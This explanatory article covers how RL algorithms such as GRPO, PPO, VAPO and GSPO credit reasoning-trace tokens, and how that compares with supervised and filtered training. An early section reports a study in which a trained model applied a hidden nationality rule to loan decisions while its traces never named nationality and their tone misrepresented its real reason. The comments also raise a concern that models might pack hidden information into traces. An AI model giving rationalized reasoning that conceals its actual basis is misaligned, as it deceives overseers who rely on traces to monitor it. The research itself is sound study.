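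The loan experiment comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the reward was for the right recommendation, and the rest was for giving a valid answer and placing the reasoning between the required tags. The model learned the rule in about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training. They appeared mostly where the model summarized the application.

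For the LessWrong post, Arditi then forced the trained model to give its recommendation immediately, without a trace. It still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases with the original instructions and in 81.3% with instructions that no longer requested an analysis. Random guessing would give about 50%. The post concludes that the trace is vestigial and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format, though that explanation is a guess. The test shows that the model can apply much of the rule without a trace, but not all of it.

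In another test from the original write-up, the researchers took 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, and had the model give a new recommendation from the unchanged trace. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all of them should have flipped if the trace played no part. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the trace for the Canadian describes a deficit of $1,090 as a minor concern, while the trace for the American describes it as a sign of financial strain. A lenient trace makes approval more likely, and for a Canadian, approval is the right answer. The tone therefore earns credit on average and is not a filler in the lemma's sense, even though it misrepresents the reason for the decision.

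A commenter on the write-up suggested how both results could be true. The model may decide based on the nationality, write a justification to match, and then read the decision back from the trace instead of working it out again. When Arditi removed the tag that closes the reasoning, so that the model could continue its trace after the switch, the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. Both kinds of test put the model in a situation that never occurred in training, so neither establishes how much it relies on the trace in normal use.

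The strongest evidence for the post's general claim comes from other rules, such as approving applicants with positive net income, or only those with negative net income. The researchers checked before training whether explicit use of the relevant attribute went together with correct answers. Training tended to make such use more common where it did and rarer where it went together with wrong answers, as the average update predicts. The changes were modest, and measuring them relied on another language model's judgement of what counts as using an attribute.

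Whether the idea extends to harder problems is still debated. The post's author expects that a model able to do five steps of a proof at once might still write out all twenty steps, but reports no test of this. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a November 2025 post, lists vestigial reasoning as one possible explanation for garbled traces, alongside unstable training that produces meaningless text.

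### Pressure on length

In the comments on *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, one reader doubted that useless tokens would survive if developers trained for a long time on answers alone, heavily penalized long traces, and tested the model on familiar kinds of input. The reader guessed that training would mostly remove tokens that don't help, and that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason at such length because their training had no length penalty. The post's author agreed that a penalty would probably fix the problem, but noted that the reward would then depend on the trace as well as the answer. The author also worried that the penalty might teach a model to pack hidden information into fewer tokens. Neither reported an experiment on this.

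The formula for average credit supports the reply in principle. Suppose the model writes or skips a filler word with equal probability, and each token reduces the reward by 0.01. Skipping the word then earns 0.01 more, which creates an average push of 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 towards skipping. But the noise in each attempt is about a hundred times larger than this push, so the accumulated push takes about 9,600 attempts to match the typical accumulated noise. A penalty of 0.01 per token would also subtract 200 points from the reward for a 20,000-token trace, when a right answer earns 1. A usable penalty has to be far smaller, which further weakens the push on any one word, although the pushes on many useless words can add up because they act on shared parameters.

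Training can push traces to be shorter even without an explicit penalty on length. The post's author suggests that a very long trace may run out of space before the answer and so get no reward, which would favour dropping unneeded words.

Traces can shrink to almost nothing. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that produces a final answer from several candidate solutions to a problem. During reinforcement learning, its responses quickly became shorter at every model size, and often the thinking part only repeated the wording of the instructions. A version trained to answer without thinking did only slightly worse. The paper's explanation is that the candidate solutions left little for detailed reasoning to add. But by the lemma, a token that adds nothing gets zero credit on average, rather than negative credit. Either something else in the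 training favoured shorter traces, or they became shorter through chance and shared parameters.

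## Do the algorithms in use carry the reward back to the trace?

The main algorithms for training reasoning models all give trace tokens a weight based on the reward for the answer. They calculate this weight in different ways, and some set it to zero for certain tokens or for whole attempts. Their standard rules don't depend on whether a token belongs to the trace or the answer.

### GRPO: one advantage for the whole attempt

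Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek. The model samples a group of attempts at each prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and a scorer gives each attempt a reward. The program then calculates

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and assigns this number to every token in the attempt.

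Suppose the model makes four attempts at the pizza problem and only the first reaches 48. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The successful attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If the first attempt has a trace of 2,000 tokens, all 2,000 get +1.73, and so do the tokens of the answer. (Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 when they calculate the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

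If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group produces no reward-driven update. This is common on hard problems. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a modified GRPO, leaves out such groups by requiring each group to have at least one right and one wrong answer.

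Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. In a group of eight with one success, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it makes the update about three times as large. With four successes, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the update only doubles. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. The bias affects the trace and the answer equally.

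In the original experiments, a neural network scored whole responses to produce the rewards, so the trace could affect the reward directly. The formula works as well with a scorer that checks only the answer. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, the verifier checks only the text between two answer tags, and the training objective applies the resulting advantage to every token of the completion.

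### PPO: credit through a value model

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, can give each token a different advantage. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Let V_t be the prediction just before token t. The program first calculates how much each token changed the prediction:

δ_t = V_(t+1) − V_t

For the last token, the actual reward R takes the place of the next prediction. A method called generalised advantage estimation then adds up these changes, giving later ones less weight:

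advantage of token t = δ_t + λ × δ_(t+1) + λ² × δ_(t+2) + …

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the predictions between token t and the end cancel out and the advantage is R − V_t, so the final reward reaches every token in full. With a lower λ, the reward's direct weight is multiplied by λ for each step back from the end. At 0.95, a common default, a token 1,000 places before the end gets the final reward with a weight of 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10^−23.

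Early tokens can still get credit through the value estimates. In the model with a one-token trace, the success rate is 0.6 at the start and 0.9 after A. Suppose a thousand filler tokens follow A and the value model predicts these rates correctly. A gets +0.3 because the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and what happens a thousand tokens later adds almost nothing. A gets this credit even in an attempt that fails, because the value model was trained on the rewards of earlier attempts, in which A usually led to success.

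If the value model wrongly predicts 0.6 after both A and B, A gets almost no credit with λ = 0.95. With λ = 1, A still gets 0.3 on average, because the sum includes the actual rewards. A lower λ reduces noise but makes the credit depend on the value model's accuracy.

### When PPO fails on long traces

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) showed that the value model can be badly wrong on long traces. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a verifier that scored only the text outside the thinking tags, giving 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, the outputs soon became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The reward did not appear to favor short outputs, so the researchers examined the advantages and found that the earlier a token came in the output, the more its advantage tended to be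 overestimated.

They identified two causes. The first is that developers often start the value model as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score finished responses. The copy gives unfinished text a low score, so its predictions tend to rise as the response grows, which gives tokens credit unrelated to the answer. The second cause is λ, which PPO also uses to calculate the value model's targets. With λ = 0.95, the final reward hardly reaches the targets for early positions, so the value model has trouble learning what early tokens are worth. The trace then gets almost no reward directly, and the value estimates provide poor information about it.

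Yuan and colleagues' solution, VC-PPO, first trains the value model on the full final rewards of outputs from a fixed policy. During the main training, it keeps λ at 1 for the value model's targets but allows a lower λ for the policy. Accuracy on AIME was 41.9% with VC-PPO, 5.6% with ordinary PPO and 35.8% with GRPO. Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the value model's at 1.

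| λ for the policy | Direct weight of the reward 1,000 tokens earlier | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × 10^−46 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 5 × 10^−23 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10^−5 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 29.4% |

The setting that delivers the whole reward to every token did worst, which the researchers attribute to its higher variance. A setting that gives early tokens practically no direct reward did almost as well as the best one. Early tokens evidently don't need the reward directly if the value model has learned from it properly.

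Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team at ByteDance, extended the method in *VAPO*. They report that ordinary PPO scored 5 on AIME 2024 and that the model ended up answering questions without any reasoning. Their full method scored 60, but only 11 without the initial training of the value model and 33 without the separate λ for the value model. A fault in how an algorithm assigns credit can thus remove the trace almost completely, even when the reward depends only on the answer.

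*VAPO* also adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the output, l:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × l)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. In the longer output, the final reward has a weight of 0.37 for a token 500 places before the end, compared with 7 × 10^−12 under a fixed λ of 0.95. Removing the length adjustment lowered the score from 60 to 45. Even with the adjustment, the reward's direct weight for the first token is only about two billionths at either length, so the training signal for the beginning of a long trace comes almost entirely through the value model.

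### Clipping and reused attempts

Sampling long traces is expensive, so programs often make several updates from one batch of attempts. PPO and GRPO correct for the change in the model after the first update by multiplying each token's advantage by a ratio:

w = probability of the token now / its probability when the model sampled it

These algorithms also clip, which means they stop pushing a token once its ratio w has moved too far in the direction of the push. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token's own term stops pushing it up once w passes 1.2 if the attempt has a positive advantage, and stops pushing it down once w drops below 0.8 if the advantage is negative. A trace word that started at a probability of 0.50 can therefore rise to 0.60 or fall to 0.40 before clipping begins, while a rare word that started at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. *DAPO* uses separate upper and lower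 limits, and *VAPO* adopts this with an upper limit of 0.28 to give unlikely tokens more room to rise.

The program checks each token separately, so it may clip one token in a trace and keep adjusting the probability of the next. Clipping does not undo earlier changes, and updates from other tokens can still change a clipped token's probability through the shared parameters.

Clipping has no effect in some training runs. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, explains that the default is one update per batch, which makes every ratio 1. A similar correction may still be necessary because developers often sample with a separate, faster program whose probabilities differ slightly from those in training. TRL normally limits the size of this correction. An alternative setting gives tokens or whole attempts a weight of zero when the two programs'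 probabilities differ too much.

### Dividing by length

The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over the attempts. In a successful attempt with an advantage of +1.73, each token gets a weight of 0.0173 if the attempt has 100 tokens and 0.00173 if it has 1,000. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.58, the weights are −0.0058 and −0.00058. Training thus favours short successes and penalises the tokens of long failures less.

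Dividing by length can give average credit to a choice that has no effect on the answer. Suppose that after A the model writes an attempt of either 100 or 200 tokens, with the same 90% success rate. With a baseline of 0.6, the average advantage is +0.3 in both cases. Dividing by length gives 0.003 per token for the short version and 0.0015 for the long one, so the model learns to prefer the short version. After B the average advantage is −0.3, so dividing by length favours the long version. Without the division, neither length would get any average credit.

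DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, and the model's responses grew longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this bias may be part of the reason. It also found the bias in popular open-source versions of PPO. Longer traces are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason more thoroughly, unless we know how the training program handled length.

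*DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token counts equally regardless of the length of its attempt. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries have adopted this kind of loss. In the ByteDance experiments, going back to separate averages for each attempt lowered the AIME score from 60 to 53. Hugging Face notes that DAPO's version reduces the length bias but doesn't eliminate it, while dividing by a constant, such as the maximum length, does.

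### One ratio for the whole attempt

The Qwen team at Alibaba objects to the separate ratios for each token in GRPO. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on a single sampled token cannot correct for the difference between the old and the new model, and mostly adds noise that builds up over long outputs. Since the reward applies to the whole output, they prefer a correction that does too. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses

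s = (probability of the whole output now / its probability when sampled)^(1/length)

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. If three trace tokens have ratios of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by its own ratio, while GSPO multiplies all three advantages by 0.997. GSPO still divides the gradient by the length of the output.

Because s is an average, it stays very close to 1 and needs much tighter limits. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. An output of 2,020 tokens reaches the upper limit when the output as a whole has become about 2.2 times as likely. Beyond that limit, GSPO drops a successful attempt from the update entirely. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this includes trace tokens whose own probabilities may have hardly changed. An attempt can also stay in the update despite large shifts at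 individual positions, if those shifts cancel out in the average.

In the Qwen team's experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO but still learned faster for the same amount of compute. The team takes this as evidence that GRPO's token-level estimates are noisy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the new ratio caused the benefit by removing the ratio as a weight but keeping the clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole attempts. The paper describes the test as preliminary, and it covers one model and one data set.

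### Staying close to a reference model

Some programs keep a copy of the model from before training, called the reference model, and penalise the policy for drifting away from it. The penalty is an estimate of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the original GRPO, the penalty for each token is

ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = probability under the reference model / probability under the policy

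It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The program multiplies it by a coefficient β and subtracts it from the quantity that training raises. At the first update on a batch, before any division by length, this makes the total weight on a token

advantage + β × (ρ − 1)

*DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. If training has made a trace word twice as likely as in the reference model, ρ is 0.5 and the extra weight is 0.04 × (−0.5) = −0.02, which is tiny next to an advantage of +1.73. If the word has become a tenth as likely, the extra weight is +0.36.

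This part of the weight does not depend on the answer. It affects the trace even when all the attempts in a group get the same reward, and pushes the model back towards its earlier wording. Algorithms apply the penalty in different places. Lambert explains that PPO subtracts each token's penalty from the reward for that token. RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other attempts as its baseline, subtracts the sum of an attempt's token penalties from the reward for the whole attempt. Both algorithms therefore calculate part of the reward from the trace's probabilities, so the reward no longer depends on the answer alone.

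Many developers of reasoning models now leave out the penalty. TRL sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 by default. Yuan and colleagues also set it to 0, because they considered their rule-based reward much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

### Which tokens count in the loss

A program has to select which tokens' log-probabilities to add up. Lambert's sample code does this by multiplying each token's log-probability by its entry in a completion mask, a list with a 1 for each token to include and a 0 for each token to leave out.

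The mask matters most when the model uses tools, such as when it sends the pizza calculation to a calculator in the middle of its trace.

| Part of the text | Where it comes from | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| The pizza problem | Prompt | 0 |
| "I need to add up the slices." | Model | 1 |
| A call to the calculator with 2 × 16 + 2 × 8 | Model | 1 |
| 48 | Calculator | 0 |
| "So Albert eats 48 slices." | Model | 1 |
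| The final answer, 48 | Model | 1 |

The 48 from the calculator has a mask of 0 because the model did not sample it. If the program included it in the update, a successful attempt would train the model to predict the calculator's output, which could encourage it to make up results instead of calling the tool. The 48 still affects the update indirectly, because the model's later tokens depend on it.

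TRL's documentation confirms this arrangement. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains that the trainer automatically builds a tool mask to keep tool results out of the loss. (Tool results still count towards the limit on total length, so a long result leaves less room for reasoning.) The loss formula in the GRPO documentation covers the completion's tokens from first to last, with no separate rule for the trace. In one of the documentation's examples, the completion is a single string with a block of thinking followed by an answer. In another, the reward function extracts the answer inside a box and ignores the rest.

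The interface for custom sampling code doesn't separate the trace from the answer either. According to Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source file for the trainer, such code must return the prompt tokens, the completion tokens and their log-probabilities. None of these marks where the trace ends and the answer begins, so a developer who wanted to leave out the trace would have to add that information.

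For an attempt with 2,000 trace tokens and 20 answer tokens, 99% of the terms in the sum belong to the trace, but some terms change the model more than others. A token that was already almost certain contributes very little (at a probability of 0.999, the slope with respect to its own score is only 0.001). If a trace ends with "So Albert eats 48 slices", the 48 in the final answer is probably such a token, and most of the update then comes from less certain choices earlier in the trace.

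## How does this differ from supervised training on answers alone?

Supervised training on answers alone raises the probability of a given answer, but its loss has no term that compares one reasoning trace with another. The model can get better at answering from a trace without learning to write the traces that help most. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward trains the model both to write helpful traces and to answer from them.

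### Two ways to leave out the trace

A developer can train on only the answer to the pizza problem, 48, in two ways. The training text can go straight from the problem to 48, or it can include a trace between them, with a mask of 0 on the trace's tokens to exclude them from the loss (the quantity that training lowers). The network still processes a masked trace as part of the context for the answer.

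| | Supervised, no trace present | Supervised, trace skipped | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask for the trace | no trace | 0 | 1 |
| Mask for the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source of the answer | Training data | Training data | The model |
| Weight on each counted token | 1 | 1 | Reward or advantage |

A wrong entry in the mask can prevent the reasoning trace from receiving credit without causing an error message. Lambert's *Lecture 4* lists wrong masking among the hardest bugs in this kind of training because the program runs normally while the model learns the wrong thing.

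Developers use supervised training both with and without the reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants of one language model, trained from the same checkpoint and mix of data. For the "Instruct" variant, the developers discarded any reasoning in the data and trained the model to answer directly. For the "Thinking" variant, they included the reasoning in the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training texts that contain a wrong first answer, a critique and a correction. A mask excludes the wrong answer from the loss, but it stays in the model's context as the model learns to produce the critique and correction.

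### The missing term

With a trace in the context, the supervised objective is

log p(y | x, z)

and its gradient has one entry for each token of the answer. For a sampled attempt, reinforcement learning uses

R(y) × (gradient of log p(z | x) + gradient of log p(y | x, z))

The supervised version lacks the first gradient in the bracket. It treats the trace as fixed text, like the prompt, so the loss is the same whether the model would write this trace in half of its attempts or in one in a million.

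Davis and Recht write the ordinary supervised objective as log p(y | x), summed over the examples. When the training text has no trace, this is the log-probability of giving the answer immediately after the prompt. It differs from the earlier formula for p(y | x), which added up all the traces that could lead to an answer. (Training on that sum would affect the trace, because p(z | x) appears in it.) The log-probability of an immediate answer has two parts:

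log p(no trace | x) + log p(y | x, no trace)

The first part pushes the model to skip the trace, whichever trace it would have written.

### One update on the same attempt

In the model with a one-token trace, the parameter a is the logit, or raw score, of A. So far the success rate after A has been fixed at 0.9. Now let a second parameter, b, set it by the same formula:

p(right | A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

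A success rate of 0.9 corresponds to b = 2.2, and the slope of log p(right | A) with respect to b is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Suppose the model writes A and then the right answer. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the two methods make these changes:

| | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, trace skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the trace logit, a | +0.5 | 0 |
| Change in the answer logit, b | +0.1 | +0.1 |
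| Probability of A | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Success rate after A | 0.900 → 0.909 | 0.900 → 0.909 |
| Overall success rate | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.600 → 0.604 |

The answer gets exactly the same push in both columns. Nearly all of the extra improvement comes from writing A more often.

After B, the success rate is only 0.3, so a right answer raises that answer's logit by 0.7 under either method, which brings the success rate after B to about 0.46. Under reinforcement learning, this success also makes B more likely, although on average the updates make B less likely. Supervised training doesn't change the probability of B. It also doesn't have to wait for the model to succeed, because the right answer comes from the data.

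If half the training texts contain A and half contain B, supervised training pushes the answer by an average of 0.05 after A and 0.35 after B. Reinforcement learning pushes the answer by an average of 0.045 after A and 0.105 after B, and it also pushes the trace logit by 0.15. Supervised training therefore mainly makes the right answer more likely after the poor trace, B, while reinforcement learning also makes that trace less likely.

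This can weaken the connection between trace and answer. One of the pizza attempts added 32 and 16 and got 46. If a developer puts that trace in the context and supplies 48 as the answer, the update trains the model to contradict its own arithmetic. Keeping only traces that lead to the right answer avoids this, but also removes the examples where the model has the most to learn.

### What a skipped trace still trains

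Supervised training on answers alone can still change how the model processes a reasoning trace, even though the loss skips the trace's tokens. The gradient from the answer runs back through the network's internal calculations at those tokens' positions, as it does in reinforcement learning. For example, an update towards the answer 48 can change how the network processes "32 + 16" in the trace.

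The model may not learn to make good use of the tokens before the answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, studied an extreme case in which filler tokens replaced the reasoning. The filler was a fixed sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a row of dots, and contained no information about the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 does better on some arithmetic tasks when such filler comes before its answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B on filler sequences from Claude, in some versions with a loss only on the tokens after "Answer:". Qwen's accuracy improved both with and without filler, and generating filler gave no additional benefit, even though the gradient could pass through the filler positions during training.

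Training on answers can also change which traces the model writes later, because all positions share parameters. Suppose one parameter affects both the logit of trace A and the logit of the right answer after A. If a supervised update on the answer raises both logits by 0.1, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the parameter affects the two logits in opposite directions, the probability of A falls to about 0.475. The direction depends on how the network connects the two logits, and the loss does not push it towards the better trace.

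### Removing the trace terms from reinforcement learning

The same difference appears in reinforcement learning if a developer gives every trace token a weight of 0. In the artificial model, this reduces the average push on the trace logit from 0.15 to 0. The model no longer learns which trace helps, although updates to shared parameters may still change how often it writes each one. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B this way on four-digit multiplication, letting it choose its own filler before the answer. After around 30 training steps, it had settled mostly on NATO alphabet words, colours and fruits.

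The paper attributes this shift to the filler's effect on the probabilities of the answer tokens. That effect alone cannot favour a type of filler in the average update, because the update lacks the term that would use it to change the filler's probability. Shared parameters are a more likely explanation. The tests after training also give little sign that the model had learned to choose useful filler. Over 10,000 problems, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference that was not statistically significant. NATO words raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points before training but lowered it by 1.7 points afterward.

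*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, removing the terms for the tokens inside the answer box and keeping those for the trace. In the artificial model, this would leave the push of 0.15 on the trace logit. Training could then raise the success rate from 0.6 to at most 0.9, by making the model always write A. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on nine benchmarks from 29.5 to 43.3. Ordinary training, with correct answers as the reward and all tokens in the update, reached 43.9. The gaps for two other models were similarly small.

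The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the mask. Ye and colleagues' method had no correct answers, so it rewarded each attempt according to how common its answer was among the model's attempts. They argue that with the answer masked, any increase in reward must come from better reasoning. But a trace often states the answer before the final boxed answer, as in "So Albert eats 48 slices", and training can still make that statement more likely.

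### Training data without traces

When the training text goes straight from the prompt to the answer, the model can quickly stop writing a trace. Suppose it starts a trace in 99% of attempts and answers immediately in the other 1%, with a separate parameter controlling that choice. The first training example raises the logit of an immediate answer by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. With a learning rate of 1, six such examples raise the share of immediate answers from 1% to about 60%.

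In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions, using responses that had no separate reasoning trace. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of outputs on chemistry questions that contained a complete, non-empty trace fell to 0%, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The training responses did include an explanation before the final answer, so these models may have moved some of their reasoning into the visible response.

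The habit of writing a reasoning trace also weakened on problems unlike the training data. With its default format, Qwen3-8B ended up writing a valid trace for only 60% of a sample of school maths problems. It solved 80% of the sample, but 98% of the problems for which it wrote a valid trace. Other results depended on how the training text represented the missing trace. After training on texts without reasoning tags, Llama-R1-8B wrote no valid traces on chemistry questions. When the texts contained an empty pair of tags, 71% of its outputs had a valid trace.

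An empty pair of tags can teach the model to write an empty trace, unless the loss skips the tags. Twist and colleagues found that skipping them preserved many more traces in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, but did not fully protect Olmo-3-7B. Its share of valid traces on the maths problems still dropped sharply during training and ended at 53%, mostly because traces broke off early. Since the loss covered only the response, shared parameters probably caused the change.

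When some training texts contain reasoning, supervised training teaches the model to write it about as often as the texts do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training a small transformer to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A quarter of the training texts gave the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the final result. The loss included the steps. The trained model wrote the steps in about 25% of its samples, and nearly all of those samples were correct. In the other samples, its answers were right half the time, the same as guessing. When it always chose the most likely token, it skipped the steps and did no better than chance, even after millions of training texts.

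Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to GRPO with a reward that checked only the last number. Within a few updates, the model was writing all the steps and had reached 100% accuracy. In the simple formula for average credit, the choice to write the steps gets a push of 0.25 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.094. The supervised push on the same choice is the share of texts with steps minus the model's share, or 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If none of the texts had steps, it would be −0.25. They also found that when they switched to GRPO too early, the outputs sometimes grew longer without the model learning to solve the task.

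### Three kinds of training on one task

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, applied both supervised versions and reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a trace. The model follows a group conversation and decides at given moments whether to speak, which is the right choice about 13% of the time. For the version with a skipped trace, they used traces from the original model that had led to the right decision. They tried three mixtures of training data, in which speaking was right in 13%, 38% or 50% of the examples.

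The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal importance to speaking and staying silent.

| Training | Score with a trace | Score without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Supervised, no trace present | 0.367 | 0.620 |
| Supervised, trace skipped, 13% speaking | 0.455 | not reported |
| Supervised, trace skipped, 38% speaking | 0.372 | not reported |
| Supervised, trace skipped, 50% speaking | 0.357 | not reported |
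| GRPO, reward for the right decision | 0.520 | not reported |

Training without a trace produced the best score, but made the model worse when it used one. This side effect may not be general, since the larger Qwen3-30B improved with a trace after the same kind of training, from 0.494 to 0.562, though on a smaller test.

When the trace was in the context but the loss skipped it, the model still wrote a trace in about 99% of cases. The researchers did not check whether the content of the traces had changed. They attribute the lower scores mainly to a shift in how readily the model speaks. After training on the 50% mixture, the model distinguished moments to speak from moments to stay silent about as well as before, but it spoke too often. The 13% mixture matched the test data, but the model trained on it still scored below the untrained model. The researchers did not report how well that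 model distinguished the two kinds of moment.

Reinforcement learning did not help here either, even though its update included the trace. The difference between 0.520 and 0.536 is within the variation Mendi and Bent found between repeated runs. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight attempts got the same reward, so GRPO gave their traces no credit. More varied sampling and larger groups reduced that share to about 3 in 16, but the scores did not improve.

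## Is it reinforcement learning, or the sampling of the trace, that makes the difference?

The sampling of the trace makes the difference, as long as the update includes the trace's tokens and weights them by the answer that follows. Reinforcement learning does this with a reward. Likelihood training and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts can do it without one.

### The trace as a hidden variable

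Suppose a developer knows that the answer to the pizza problem is 48 and wants to make that answer as likely as possible. Supervised training on answers alone raises the probability of 48 after one particular context, with a given trace or none. The developer could instead raise log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the total probability of 48 over every trace the model might write first. The trace is then a hidden variable, because the data contain the problem and the answer but not the steps between them. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, trained models on this objective. The rule of calculus behind REINFORCE also gives its gradient:

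gradient of log p(y | x) = sum over all z of p(z | x, y) × (gradient of log p(z | x) + gradient of log p(y | x, z))

The weight p(z | x, y) is called the posterior. It is the probability that the model wrote trace z, given that it reached answer y:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

This formula has no reward in it, but it does have the trace term, the gradient of log p(z | x), which supervised training on answers alone lacks. (Phan and colleagues mostly assume that the trace fully determines the answer, for example because it ends with "The answer is (a)". In that case the answer term drops out and only the trace term is left.)

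In the model with a one-token trace, 45% of attempts write A and get the right answer, and 15% write B and get the right answer. Given a right answer, the probability of A is therefore 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. The slope with respect to the trace logit is

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.25

This is the expected reward's slope of 0.15 divided by 0.6, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. So for a single problem, maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. A filler word gets no average credit from either, because knowing that the answer was right doesn't change the probability that the model wrote "so".

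A program can't sample directly from the posterior, so Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, stores one trace for each problem. At each step the model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the right answer. The update makes the stored traces more likely, ignoring any that are still wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the stored trace changes about once in a hundred tries. A refined version also subtracts a multiple of the new trace's gradient, which works like a baseline and makes wrong traces less likely. Phan and colleagues report that TRICE did better than supervised training on human-written solutions, both on school maths problems and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

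### Filtered imitation

A simpler way to train on traces from the posterior is to sample many attempts, discard those with wrong answers, and fine-tune on the full text of the rest. Out of 100 attempts by the artificial model, about 45 contain A and the right answer, and 15 contain B and the right answer. The other 40 are discarded, so A appears in 75% of the remaining texts. The supervised push on the trace logit is the share of A in these texts minus the model's probability of writing A, or 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

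Davis and Recht prove that if a program keeps sampling until it has a set number of right answers, then takes one supervised step on them, that step on average follows the gradient of the log-probability of a right answer. They add that even ordinary supervised learning could work this way if a program sampled outputs until one matched the given label, although this would be very inefficient.

A developer who says that a model had "only supervised fine-tuning" may therefore still have trained its traces based on its answers. Sampling alone does not do this. If the program skipped the filter and imitated all 100 attempts, A would appear in half of them and the average push would be 0. The push would also be 0 if a mask excluded the trace tokens.

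The exact match holds only for the first step, because after that the texts come from an older version of the model. But repeated rounds reach the same result. Suppose only the trace can change, and each round trains the model until its probability of choosing A, p(A), matches A's share of the filtered texts. Then p(A) rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the first round, to 0.9 in the second and to 0.96 in the third. Each round triples the odds of A because A succeeds three times as often as B.

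### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this kind of loop in *STaR* with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For everyday-knowledge questions, they put ten worked examples in the prompt, had the model write a trace and an answer for each training question, and fine-tuned it on the attempts with right answers. The fine-tuned model then produced the next round of attempts. *STaR* describes the method as an approximate policy gradient, because removing a failed attempt from the data has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.

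The approximation is loose in several ways. The model always picked its most likely tokens instead of sampling at random, so each round produced only one trace per problem, with no alternatives to compare it with. The program also took many training steps on the same texts, and restarted from the original GPT-J in every round to avoid overfitting.

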